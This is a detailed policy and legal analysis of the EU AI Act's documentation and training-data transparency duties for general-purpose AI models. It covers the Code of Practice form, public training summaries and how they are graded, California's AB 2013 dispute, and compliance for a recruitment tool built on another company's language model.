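The missing figures matter if the company wants to fine-tune the model, because it becomes a provider if fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The company could estimate the original compute with the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, but it has only a range for the number of parameters (*P*) and no figure for the number of training tokens (*D*). If it assumes between 2 and 36 trillion tokens, as in the earlier examples, its estimate runs from 6 × 10²² to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 54-fold difference.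 It would probably have to use the Commission's fallback threshold for undisclosed compute.

For most customers, that is a minor inconvenience, but the empty boxes for languages and bias seem worse. A company that builds a recruitment tool has good reason to ask whether the training data included much Polish and what the developer did about bias in it. The developer must record both answers, but the form does not mark either as information for the company.

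The entry on uses can also leave customers unsure what is restricted, because the developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, in a recommended 200 words. A customer who receives a list of intended uses that doesn't mention recruitment, for example, may not know whether recruitment is restricted. The developer has the same choice when describing the types of system that the model can or should not be integrated into. A developer that wants to be useful should describe both in each case.

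### No field for test results

A developer could complete the downstream part of the form for the model in the CV example roughly as follows:

> The model is a transformer with 5–15 billion parameters. It accepts text inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and produces text. It is intended for drafting, summarising, translation, data analysis and decision support. We trained it on text from web crawling, public datasets and synthetic data, and removed duplicates, advertisements and pages with very little text.

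Together with the names, dates, licence, acceptable use policy and technical instructions, this would fill every box meant for downstream providers. The software company would still not learn that the model was right about 86% of English CVs but only 62% of Polish ones, even though the developer has measured both.

This omission is hard to reconcile with Article 53, which in the European Commission's text requires documentation that gives authorities evaluation results and downstream providers a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the part of Annex XI that applies to every provider has no item for results or limitations, and neither does Annex XII. Both mention testing only in connection with the data used for it. The form follows the annexes and has the same gap. Its closest equivalent to a limitations field is the entry for systems the model should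 not be integrated into, and the developer can list suitable systems instead.

Article 53 seems to require evaluation results even for models without systemic risk. It mentions the results itself and describes the contents of both annexes as a minimum, and a list of input formats and licence terms cannot give anyone a good understanding of what a model does badly. A developer could argue that the annexes define what Article 53 requires, because Annex XI requires evaluation results in a separate section for models with systemic risk, which would seem unnecessary if everyone already had to provide them. But that section can also be read as a demand for more detail, since it covers evaluation strategies, criteria and metrics as well as scores.

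Signatories to the Code commit to documenting "at least" what is in the form, so a careful developer can attach a capability statement like the one in the previous section. The Commission could also add test results to what Annex XII requires, since Article 53 lets it amend both annexes by delegated act in light of technological developments. That would be better than relying on each developer's goodwill.

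### Asking for more

The Code partly fills the gap by letting downstream providers request more information. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests and supply what providers need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to their product and to comply with the Act. They must answer within 14 days of a request, unless circumstances are exceptional.

A vague request will probably get a vague answer. The software company might write:

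> We are building a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Germany and Poland. Please send us any test results you have for CVs or similar documents, broken down by language, with the model version and prompt you used. Please also tell us about any differences you found by applicants' names, sex or age, and what you did about bias in the training data. We need this to integrate the model safely and to prepare for our duties as the provider of a high-risk system.

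The last sentence is there because the Code joins two purposes, understanding the model and complying with the Act, with "and". A reluctant developer might argue that both must apply, and that the second does not yet apply because the high-risk rules for recruitment do not begin until December 2027. The company can reply that it could hardly comply on the first day without preparing beforehand.

Even a cooperative developer can provide only the information it has. The Code refers to providing information and does not clearly require new tests, so "we have not tested the model on CVs" may be a complete answer. That answer is still useful because the company then knows it has to do the testing itself. The developer may also withhold trade secrets.

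The more serious weakness is that customers have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it. The software company knows to ask about Polish but may not think to ask whether the model overlooks the second page of long CVs. Each answer also goes only to the company that asked, so a hundred customers may have to send the same question. Developers could avoid much of this by publishing the answers to common questions.

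Customers may have to ask even for the basic documents. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page directs them to an online form for requesting model documentation. OpenAI says it will acknowledge and review requests, but the page gives no deadline. This is probably compatible with the Code, which expects developers to publish a contact for such requests, but it is harder to reconcile with the instruction on the Code's Model Documentation Form to provide the information proactively. Having to request documents also slows down customers who want to compare several models before choosing one. OpenAI does publish its system cards, which contain more about test results than the Model Documentation Form would.

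Mistral has put its technical documentation online. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the training data section for one model, which describes a dataset "encompassing multiple languages and geographies". A customer interested in Polish would learn almost nothing from that, so publishing the documentation is an improvement only if it contains specific information.

### Keeping the record

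Signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release a new version of the model. They must also keep older versions of the documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market.

Under the third draft of the Code, developers had to keep documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model, a rule that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*. If a developer released a model in March 2026 and withdrew it in March 2032, it would have had to keep the documentation until March 2042. The final rule counts from release, so the developer could discard the documentation in March 2036, four years after the last customer could have started using the model. A job applicant who challenges a rejection from 2032 may need to know which version of the model the employer's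 tool was using, and what the developer knew about that version at the time.

The developer must also check the quality and integrity of the documentation, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes. The Code encourages developers to follow established protocols and technical standards for this but doesn't name any. A developer could make one person responsible for each entry, link every figure to the log or test file it came from, and save a locked copy on the day of release. The form already has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update.

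These checks catch a mistyped figure or an overwritten file but do not show whether a statement is true. The developer can send the form to customers without any outside review.

### The additional file for models with systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk must keep a second file that, unlike the first, includes evaluation results. Section 2 of Annex XI requires this file to describe in detail how the provider evaluated the model, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also cover adversarial testing, fine-tuning and other adaptations, and how the system's software components fit together.

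The Code's safety and security chapter requires four documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They describe the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems (as far as the provider knows), its evaluations, and the safety measures the provider has adopted. The provider must keep them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market and give them to the AI Office on request. It must also be able to show how it made its main decisions about systemic risk, but it need not collect these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

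This file is separate from the Model Report, and downstream providers have no automatic right to see either. They can read the summaries that the model's provider publishes, but the provider has to publish these only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safety measures if disclosed, and it doesn't have to publish a report for a model that is similar to an already safe one.

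The companies that build on the most powerful models are therefore not much better off than other customers. They may be able to read about the model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but the form still has no field for its error rate on CVs.

### The dispute over confidentiality

While experts were drafting the Code, companies objected to much of what they would have to disclose. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission, argued that describing each training stage, or how a model's architecture differs from standard practice, could reveal trade secrets. It also argued that readers might misinterpret figures such as the compute needed to run a model, because there is no standard way to measure them, and that a list of high-risk systems in which customers may use the model could confuse the companies that build on it. The submission also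 raised concerns about information hazards, meaning facts that help people cause harm.

The trade-secret argument for withholding details of training is strong. A developer may spend a great deal finding out which data mixture or sequence of training steps works best, and a rival who reads about it gets the result for free. Officials are bound by confidentiality, but customers are harder to control, and some of the companies entitled to documentation also develop models. It is therefore reasonable to give customers less detail about training than officials receive.

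A later submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for four specific changes to the form on the grounds that these items went beyond the Act or exposed trade secrets. Only one of the four items is absent from the final version:

| Item the submission opposed | Final form |
|---|---|
| How the model's architecture departs from standard practice | No longer a separate item |
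| Amount of data as a figure instead of a range | Still a figure, for authorities only |
| Models and methods used to generate synthetic data | Still included, for authorities only |
| Compute used to run the model | Still included, for authorities only |

Downstream providers lost more information than authorities did. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have given downstream providers the exact number of parameters, a general description of the training data and the periods in which the developer collected it. They would also have received a list of restricted tasks and any high-risk uses the model was suitable for. The software company could have checked whether recruitment was on that list. The final form gives the company a range for the number of parameters and a description of uses that may omit the restrictions.

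Critics thought the drafts already allowed too much secrecy. CAIDP, a US-based research and advocacy group, complained that the third draft required developers to disclose little more than "contact details" to the public. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the same draft, called the overall reduction in transparency concerning for smaller actors, which have less power to negotiate for information. After the final version appeared, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a group of members of the European Parliament had accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute. The final Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation.

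Neither side's general case settles how to treat a particular item. One way to decide is to ask whether a rival could learn it by using the model. A rival cannot discover the training recipe this way, at least not easily, but anyone with access to the model can give it 500 Polish CVs and count the errors. The developer therefore loses no real secret by publishing the model's score for Polish, and customers don't each have to repeat the test. The developer may lose some sales, which probably explains some of the reluctance, but the Act's protection of trade secrets does not extend to a model's reputation.

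Security justifies withholding some test results, such as the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards or the steps in planning an attack where the model helped most. It is a poor reason for withholding ordinary error rates. The decision is less clear for measures against bias, because a full description might reveal how the developer filters its data. The developer could avoid most of that problem by publishing a paragraph on which groups and languages it checked and what it found.

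Developers sometimes have a less respectable reason for secrecy. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees admitted that some of the training data was copyrighted and that distributing it could cause legal trouble. Developers in this position often published only basic facts, such as the size of the dataset. What they withheld may be confidential in the ordinary sense, but the public has an obvious interest in it.

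### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta had refused two weeks earlier, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic signed, saying that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability and, if implemented thoughtfully, would help Europe benefit from AI.

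The European Commission named 28 signatories in April 2026. By September, its list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, with eight names gone and one added. The Commission does not explain the change. The missing names are small organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and all the large developers that signed remain. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show its compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in another way.

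### What signing changes

The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Article 53 lets a developer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Following the Code does not create that presumption, and Oliver and Bommasani state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

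Signing the Code still has practical benefits. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which should make its demands more predictable and reduce their paperwork. The Commission could also give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU under a provision of Article 56 reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*.

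Because the form has no field for test results, a developer that completes it but publishes no error rates may seem to have done its job if officials mainly check whether signatories have followed the Code. A customer that wants those error rates should therefore ask for them in writing and note the date. If a signatory has not answered after 14 days, the customer can point to a specific broken commitment, which is much easier to prove than a failure to provide a "good understanding". A customer of Meta or xAI can rely only on the general duty in Article 53, which has no fixed deadline.

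## Publishing a summary of the training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its model's training content. The summary is shorter than the documents that providers give to officials and customers, which members of the public cannot demand. All providers must use the same template, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), including those that refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did.

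The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The template, part by part

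The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It need not cover documents that the model only looks up while someone is using it.

| Part | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Types of data, a size band for each, languages, latest collection date | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, with links | Names of smaller ones |
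| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | Who the rightsholders are |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, main domains | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other services | How much it used |
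| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | How much it used |
| Data processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Internal details of its filters |

The size bands are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. The blogger Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters.

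A band can still help a company that wants to fine-tune a model without becoming its provider. The software company in the CV example knew only that the model had 5 to 15 billion parameters. If the summary puts the text in the top band, the original training took at least 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 10²³ FLOP, three times the fallback threshold the company would otherwise have to use.

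A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used, so at most 33 datasets of each type can qualify. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it must name each dataset with more than 300 billion. It could describe the rest in general terms, without naming a 50-billion-token collection of Polish text that might matter a great deal to a Polish customer.

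A provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped itself, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A provider that used content from 2 million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so they would list 1,000 of the same 2 million. A small website, such as a poet's, would probably not appear on either list. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

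The domain rule also has a large gap. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. The Commission treats its collections as public datasets, so a provider that takes a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl has to name the collection but not the newspaper.

### What readers can do with the summary

The template is designed mainly for people who want to enforce their rights. A newspaper can look for its domain in the list, block the crawler by name in future, and check whether the provider claims to respect opt-outs. EU copyright law allows companies to mine published works for data unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. If the newspaper suspects an infringement, it has to pursue the matter itself, because the AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works.

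People who use a chatbot can find out whether its provider trained the model on users' conversations, but not whether their own were included. A developer can see whether a competitor has named the developer's model as a source of synthetic data. The applicant rejected by the supermarket learns very little, because the summary does not cover how anyone uses the model.

The Commission also hopes that downstream providers will use the summary to judge how diverse the data is and correct for gaps. The summary partly makes up for a weakness in the Code's Model Documentation Form, under which only authorities receive information about the languages in the data. The provider must describe those languages in the public summary, with particular attention to the official languages of the EU. The software company can therefore check the summary for Polish before it contacts the developer.

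Researchers can use named datasets to look for benchmark questions that leaked into training. Two non-profits, CAIDP and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argued to a US court that undisclosed training data can hide such contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The EU template helps only if the provider identifies its datasets precisely. A 500-question benchmark is far too small for the provider to have to name it, so researchers have to search the large datasets for copies. For Common Crawl, they need to know which edition the provider used.

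### What training data reveals about capabilities

A description of training data is most useful for showing what a model has had little chance to learn. If a summary lists no Kashubian, a minority language of northern Poland, the model will probably write it badly. If the data ends in March 2026, the model will have no information about an employment law passed in April unless someone supplies the text.

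Presence in the data is weaker evidence of ability, but it can still guide a buyer. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, published a summary for its model Bielik v3 that mentions Polish and EU legal and administrative texts, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A company that handles Polish official letters would have good reason to shortlist Bielik. It would still have to test the model, because the template does not require developers to state the share of each language or subject. In the CV example, the developer's summary could truthfully list both English and Polish without showing that the model is much less accurate on Polish CVs.

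Many abilities have no obvious source dataset. A model may rank CVs fairly well without having seen any collection of ranked CVs, because it has learned something about jobs, qualifications and comparison from millions of unrelated pages. Nobody could have inferred that ability from a list of sources, and removing any one source might not have prevented it.

Later training weakens the inference further. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.5 system card that it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning. What a model learns this way depends heavily on the problems it attempts and the rule for rewarding its answers. The template covers human and synthetic data from this stage but has no field for the reward rule. Two developers could describe nearly identical data even if one rewarded its model for admitting uncertainty and the other rewarded guessing.

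The software company should therefore use the summary to decide what to test first, but should not rely on it to promise a customer that the product works in Polish.

### How researchers grade the summaries

Whether readers can do any of this depends on how well providers fill in the template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and gives more weight to the important ones, such as the details of data sources. A second person then verifies the scores.

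Each summary gets a transparency grade, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which measures whether people can find and understand the information well enough to act on it. A provider that publishes a full list of datasets in a document nobody can find would do well on transparency but badly on usefulness.

The researchers chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the method with rightsholders or other intended readers. They had no access to the training data, so a false summary could still earn an A.

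In January 2026 they searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The best was for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, with A for transparency and A+ for usefulness. Phi-4 got D and F. Their transparency scores for each part were:

| Part of the template | Apertus | Phi-4 |
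|---|---|---|
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Scraped data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |

The two documents identify the model and its provider about equally well, and each got roughly half marks for clarity there. They differ in how they describe where the data came from. The Swiss team filled in every field, writing "not applicable" where necessary. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question. Its document had no section on user data.

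The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, because it did not call the document an Article 53 summary and, having released Phi-4 in December 2024, has until August 2027 to publish one. The perfect scores for Apertus also need some care. The evaluators did not mark its sections on scraped and user data for clarity or comprehension, which suggests that there was nothing to describe. Bria AI got an A for usefulness for an image model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The grades reflect how well a provider completed the form, so a reader may learn less about the training data from a summary graded A than from one graded B.

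OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is more typical of the large developers. It follows the template's structure, and the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, scored it at 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. The section on scraped data scored only 24% for usefulness. Even the field for the model's name can be unclear. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) lists four versions of Apertus 1.5 by name, whereas OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A customer using a later version has to guess whether the summary covers it.

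### The figures in December 2026

The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026, up from 39 in August. The lab had graded 64 of them and was still evaluating the other 16.

Only 11 of the 64 summaries got B+ or better for usefulness. Adobe is the only large company among their providers; the others include Pleias, Hugging Face and OpenLLM France. None of the graded summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI got higher than a C for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4's summary got a D+ for both qualities.

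The tracker also lists 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary but couldn't find one for, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. Some of the summaries may exist on obscure pages, and some of the models may be covered by a related model's summary. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

Many of the low grades have the same causes. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which edition. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did.

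### Why developers write so little

Developers' main argument for keeping the summaries short is that their choice of data is a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Google and OpenAI pointed to how new the duty is, telling journalists who asked about missing summaries in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements.

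Blankvoort and colleagues answer that small organisations with far less money have already produced good summaries. This refutes the complaint that the template is too difficult, but it is less convincing as a response to concerns about secrecy, because several of those organisations had made openness part of their purpose and had little to keep secret.

Open Future, a European think tank, disputes the secrecy argument, contending that a properly completed summary would reveal no meaningful trade secrets because developers all pretrain on much the same public material. It suspects that developers were buying time before enforcement began and did not want to admit how similar their data was.

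Open Future probably goes too far, because a rival could get an idea from an unusual source in a list of domains. But the Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it decided that providers could withhold the mix of data and the names of licensors. The template has no exception that lets them leave out the domains as well. Fear of lawsuits may be the stronger motive for withholding the list. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a published list of domains would be useful evidence in such a case. That risk does not justify withholding the list, since the summary exists partly to help rightsholders bring claims.

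### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones, and has no compute threshold or general exemption for small companies or open models. As Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers must publish a high-level summary on 12 topics. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

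California's law does not require developers to list the domains they scraped, so a newspaper would learn less from a California disclosure than from a properly completed EU summary. The California disclosure may be more helpful on capabilities, because developers must explain how the data contributes to the system. But these disclosures can be very general. OpenAI published a single disclosure that groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and information from users.

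AB 2013 contains no penalties, and California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. California replies that the law requires only factual product information, which helps people compare systems and understand where their biases and limitations might come from. The state also says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

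On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than other speech.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. This is a fair question, because the 12 topics are a minimum and the law does not say how much detail is enough. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the main case until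 then.

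## Using the documentation to manage risk in a product

The software company that builds the CV tool now has the model's documentation and perhaps a few answers from the developer. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to show that the whole tool, including the part that runs on another company's model, meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through almost the same problem with developers and compliance staff at a bank.

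Punzi and colleagues describe a system that extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers that can be compared, scores each applicant against the job and produces a shortlist. HR staff make the final decision. Another company's language model does much of this work, and the system's builder does not fine-tune it. The researchers pay most attention to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps secret, because these make evidence hardest to gather.

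### What the Act demands of a recruitment tool

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for the tool itself:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** the company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise for as long as the tool is in use. The obvious risk here is that the tool unfairly excludes some applicants.
- **Data (Article 10):** the data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company must look for biases and gaps in it.
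- **Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV):** a file explains how the tool works, why the company designed it that way and how it performed in tests, including for the groups of people it will assess.
- **Logs (Article 12):** the tool automatically records events, so that someone can later trace what went wrong.
- **Instructions (Article 13):** the supermarket learns what the tool is for, what its limits are and how to interpret a score.
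- **Human oversight (Article 14):** recruiters can understand, question and override the ranking.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** the tool reaches an "appropriate" level of each and keeps to it.

The Act does not say what level of accuracy is appropriate for ranking warehouse workers. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in such details, and Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that these bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. The company will assess its own tool. According to the AI Omnibus, the European Union currently needs outside assessment bodies for only one of the uses listed in Annex III, biometrics. An official therefore might not read the company's evidence until something goes wrong.

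Punzi and colleagues turned the seven articles and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items, with 488 questions to help a builder gather evidence. One question is which languages the tool supports and how the builder checked any translation. Another is which features of a candidate the builder assumes will predict good work. To answer it, the builder could remove one feature at a time, such as the name of a university, from a set of CVs and record how much the scores change.

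The researchers have not yet tried the checklist with builders in real projects. It would be a lot of work for a small builder, since one person spending an hour on each question would need about three months. The Omnibus also simplifies smaller firms' documentation duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but a shorter file still has to contain the accuracy figures.

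### What the model's provider leaves out

The table below compares what the software company must show with what developers must give downstream providers or publish, as described in the previous two sections.

| What the builder must show | What the model's provider must supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall and for the groups the tool will assess | A "good understanding" of capabilities and limitations, with no field for test results | Accuracy by language, sex, age or other group |
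| That it has looked for bias and reduced it | Type, origin and curation of the training data | Measures against bias, and how well they worked |
| That its test CVs resemble real ones | Accepted inputs and their maximum size; languages in the data | How much data there was in each language, and which documents the developer tested |
| How the tool computes a score | Architecture, and a range for the number of parameters | Why the model gives one applicant a higher score than another |
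| Logs of what the tool did | Technical means of integration | Logs kept on the developer's servers |
| Steady performance over the tool's life | Version, release date and updated documentation | Advance notice of model changes and their effect on results |

The company can fill some of these gaps itself. It can use its own CVs to measure the tool's accuracy for each group of applicants. It cannot find out what the developer did about bias in the training data, but it can measure bias in the tool's shortlists, which matters more to applicants. It cannot know in advance when the developer will replace the model.

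Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers should at least provide any information relevant to compliance that the builder cannot reasonably obtain itself. The builder would then have the strongest claim to server logs and change notices, and a weaker claim to existing test results, because it can run its own tests.

It is less clear how much the company must prove about the model's training data. Because the company doesn't train a model itself, Punzi and colleagues apply Article 10 to the CVs it uses for testing. Schnurr thinks suppliers may also need to describe the quality of the model's training data, any gaps in it, and how it was checked for bias. If authorities adopt this broader reading, the company will depend on records that the developer currently shares only with authorities.

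### Asking for more information

A written request is the easiest remedy. It might take a day to prepare, and a developer that signed the Code of Practice must normally answer within 14 days, though it only has to provide information it already has.

The company should tell the developer which duty each question relates to. Schnurr argues that a supplier must provide only the information necessary for a specific obligation, and may decline broad or speculative requests. A developer could more easily refuse a request for "everything you have on bias" than one for accuracy figures by language, which the company needs for Article 15. Schnurr also thinks that builders may ask more about a component that strongly affects the risk, so a model that scores applicants justifies more questions than one that only reads dates from a CV.

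Requests do not help a company with problems it does not suspect. If another customer discovers that the model marks down applicants for career breaks, the developer has to pass this on unprompted. Schnurr calls this a "push" as opposed to a "pull".

Some builders do not know whom to ask, because they rent their model through a cloud service and have no contract with its developer. Schnurr recommends passing questions and answers between builder and developer through the cloud service, along the chain of existing contracts. This is practical, but each extra firm adds delay, and Schnurr concedes that the Act barely covers the upper links of the chain. Builders can still demand the basic documentation directly from the developer, because Article 53 does not require a contract between them.

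### Contract terms

A contract can secure the things that a request cannot. Article 25(4), in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access" and other help in a written agreement. The Omnibus postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules, so until December 2027 the company has to rely on bargaining. It might ask for a term like this:

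> The supplier will give 60 days' notice before changing the model or its safety filters, and will keep the old version available for six months after the change. It will keep logs of the customer's requests for a year and release them when the customer investigates a fault. It will report any serious problem that could affect the ranking of applicants within three days of discovering it.

The notice and the overlap between versions would give the company time to repeat its tests. The company would have to pay lawyers' fees and perhaps a higher price, and it may have too little bargaining power to get the term at all. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. They mention two sets of clauses that companies can adapt in the meantime, one supported by the Commission for public buyers of AI and the other from the Society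 for Computers and Law.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe what can happen without such protection. Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. It could appeal only through an online form. A recruitment company would at least notice if it lost access, but an unannounced change to the model could be worse, because the tool would keep producing rankings that nobody had tested.

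Developers may also avoid Article 25(4) by forbidding high-risk uses. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be free to do this unless they know about the use and have accepted it. That is sensible for a search engine whose owner does not know that a recruitment tool is sending it queries. It is harder to accept for language models, because only a few companies supply them. If all of these companies excluded recruitment in their terms, the builders of recruitment tools would have to give up their products or quietly break the terms, and applicants would be no safer. Microsoft, which offers such models to business customers, was among the companies that gave support or input to Schnurr's paper, although the views are Schnurr's own.

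### Testing the tool

Testing costs more than a request or a contract, but it measures the tool that applicants will actually face. Suppose the company runs the tool on 1,000 past applications from each of two groups, A and B. It shortlists 30% of group A and 24% of group B, a gap of 6 percentage points. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

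where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shortlisting rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applications. The margin is 3.9 points, so the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one test in 400.

The company can conclude that the tool really does shortlist group A more often, at least among applicants like these. It cannot yet conclude that the tool treats equally qualified people differently. It could ask experienced recruiters, who have not seen the scores, to judge which applicants were qualified. Two very different results would be consistent with the same 30% and 24%:

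| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **First possibility** | | |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 260 of 400 (65%) | 208 of 320 (65%) |
| Other applicants shortlisted | 40 of 600 | 32 of 680 |
| **Second possibility** | | |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 260 of 400 (65%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Other applicants shortlisted | 40 of 600 | 40 of 600 |

In the first case, qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being shortlisted, and the gap arises mostly because fewer members of group B were qualified. In the second, a qualified member of group B is 15 percentage points less likely to be shortlisted, and the company should not sell the tool until it finds out why. The first result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the recruiters' judgments may also be biased.

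Changing only the name on each CV would test whether names contribute to the gap. Suppose that, out of 1,000 CVs, 40 pass a fixed cut-off score only with a name typical of group A and 25 pass only with a name typical of group B. The pass rates then differ by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 0 to 3, so names alone would probably not explain the whole gap. The company could then look at career breaks, foreign qualifications or the language of the CV.

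The company could not have learned about the 6-point gap from any model document, because shortlisting rates depend on the company's prompt, cut-off score, job requirements and applicants, and the developer knew none of these. The documentation can still suggest an explanation. In the earlier example, the developer measured 86% accuracy on English CVs and 62% on Polish ones. If members of group B apply in Polish more often, the company should compare the groups again within each language.

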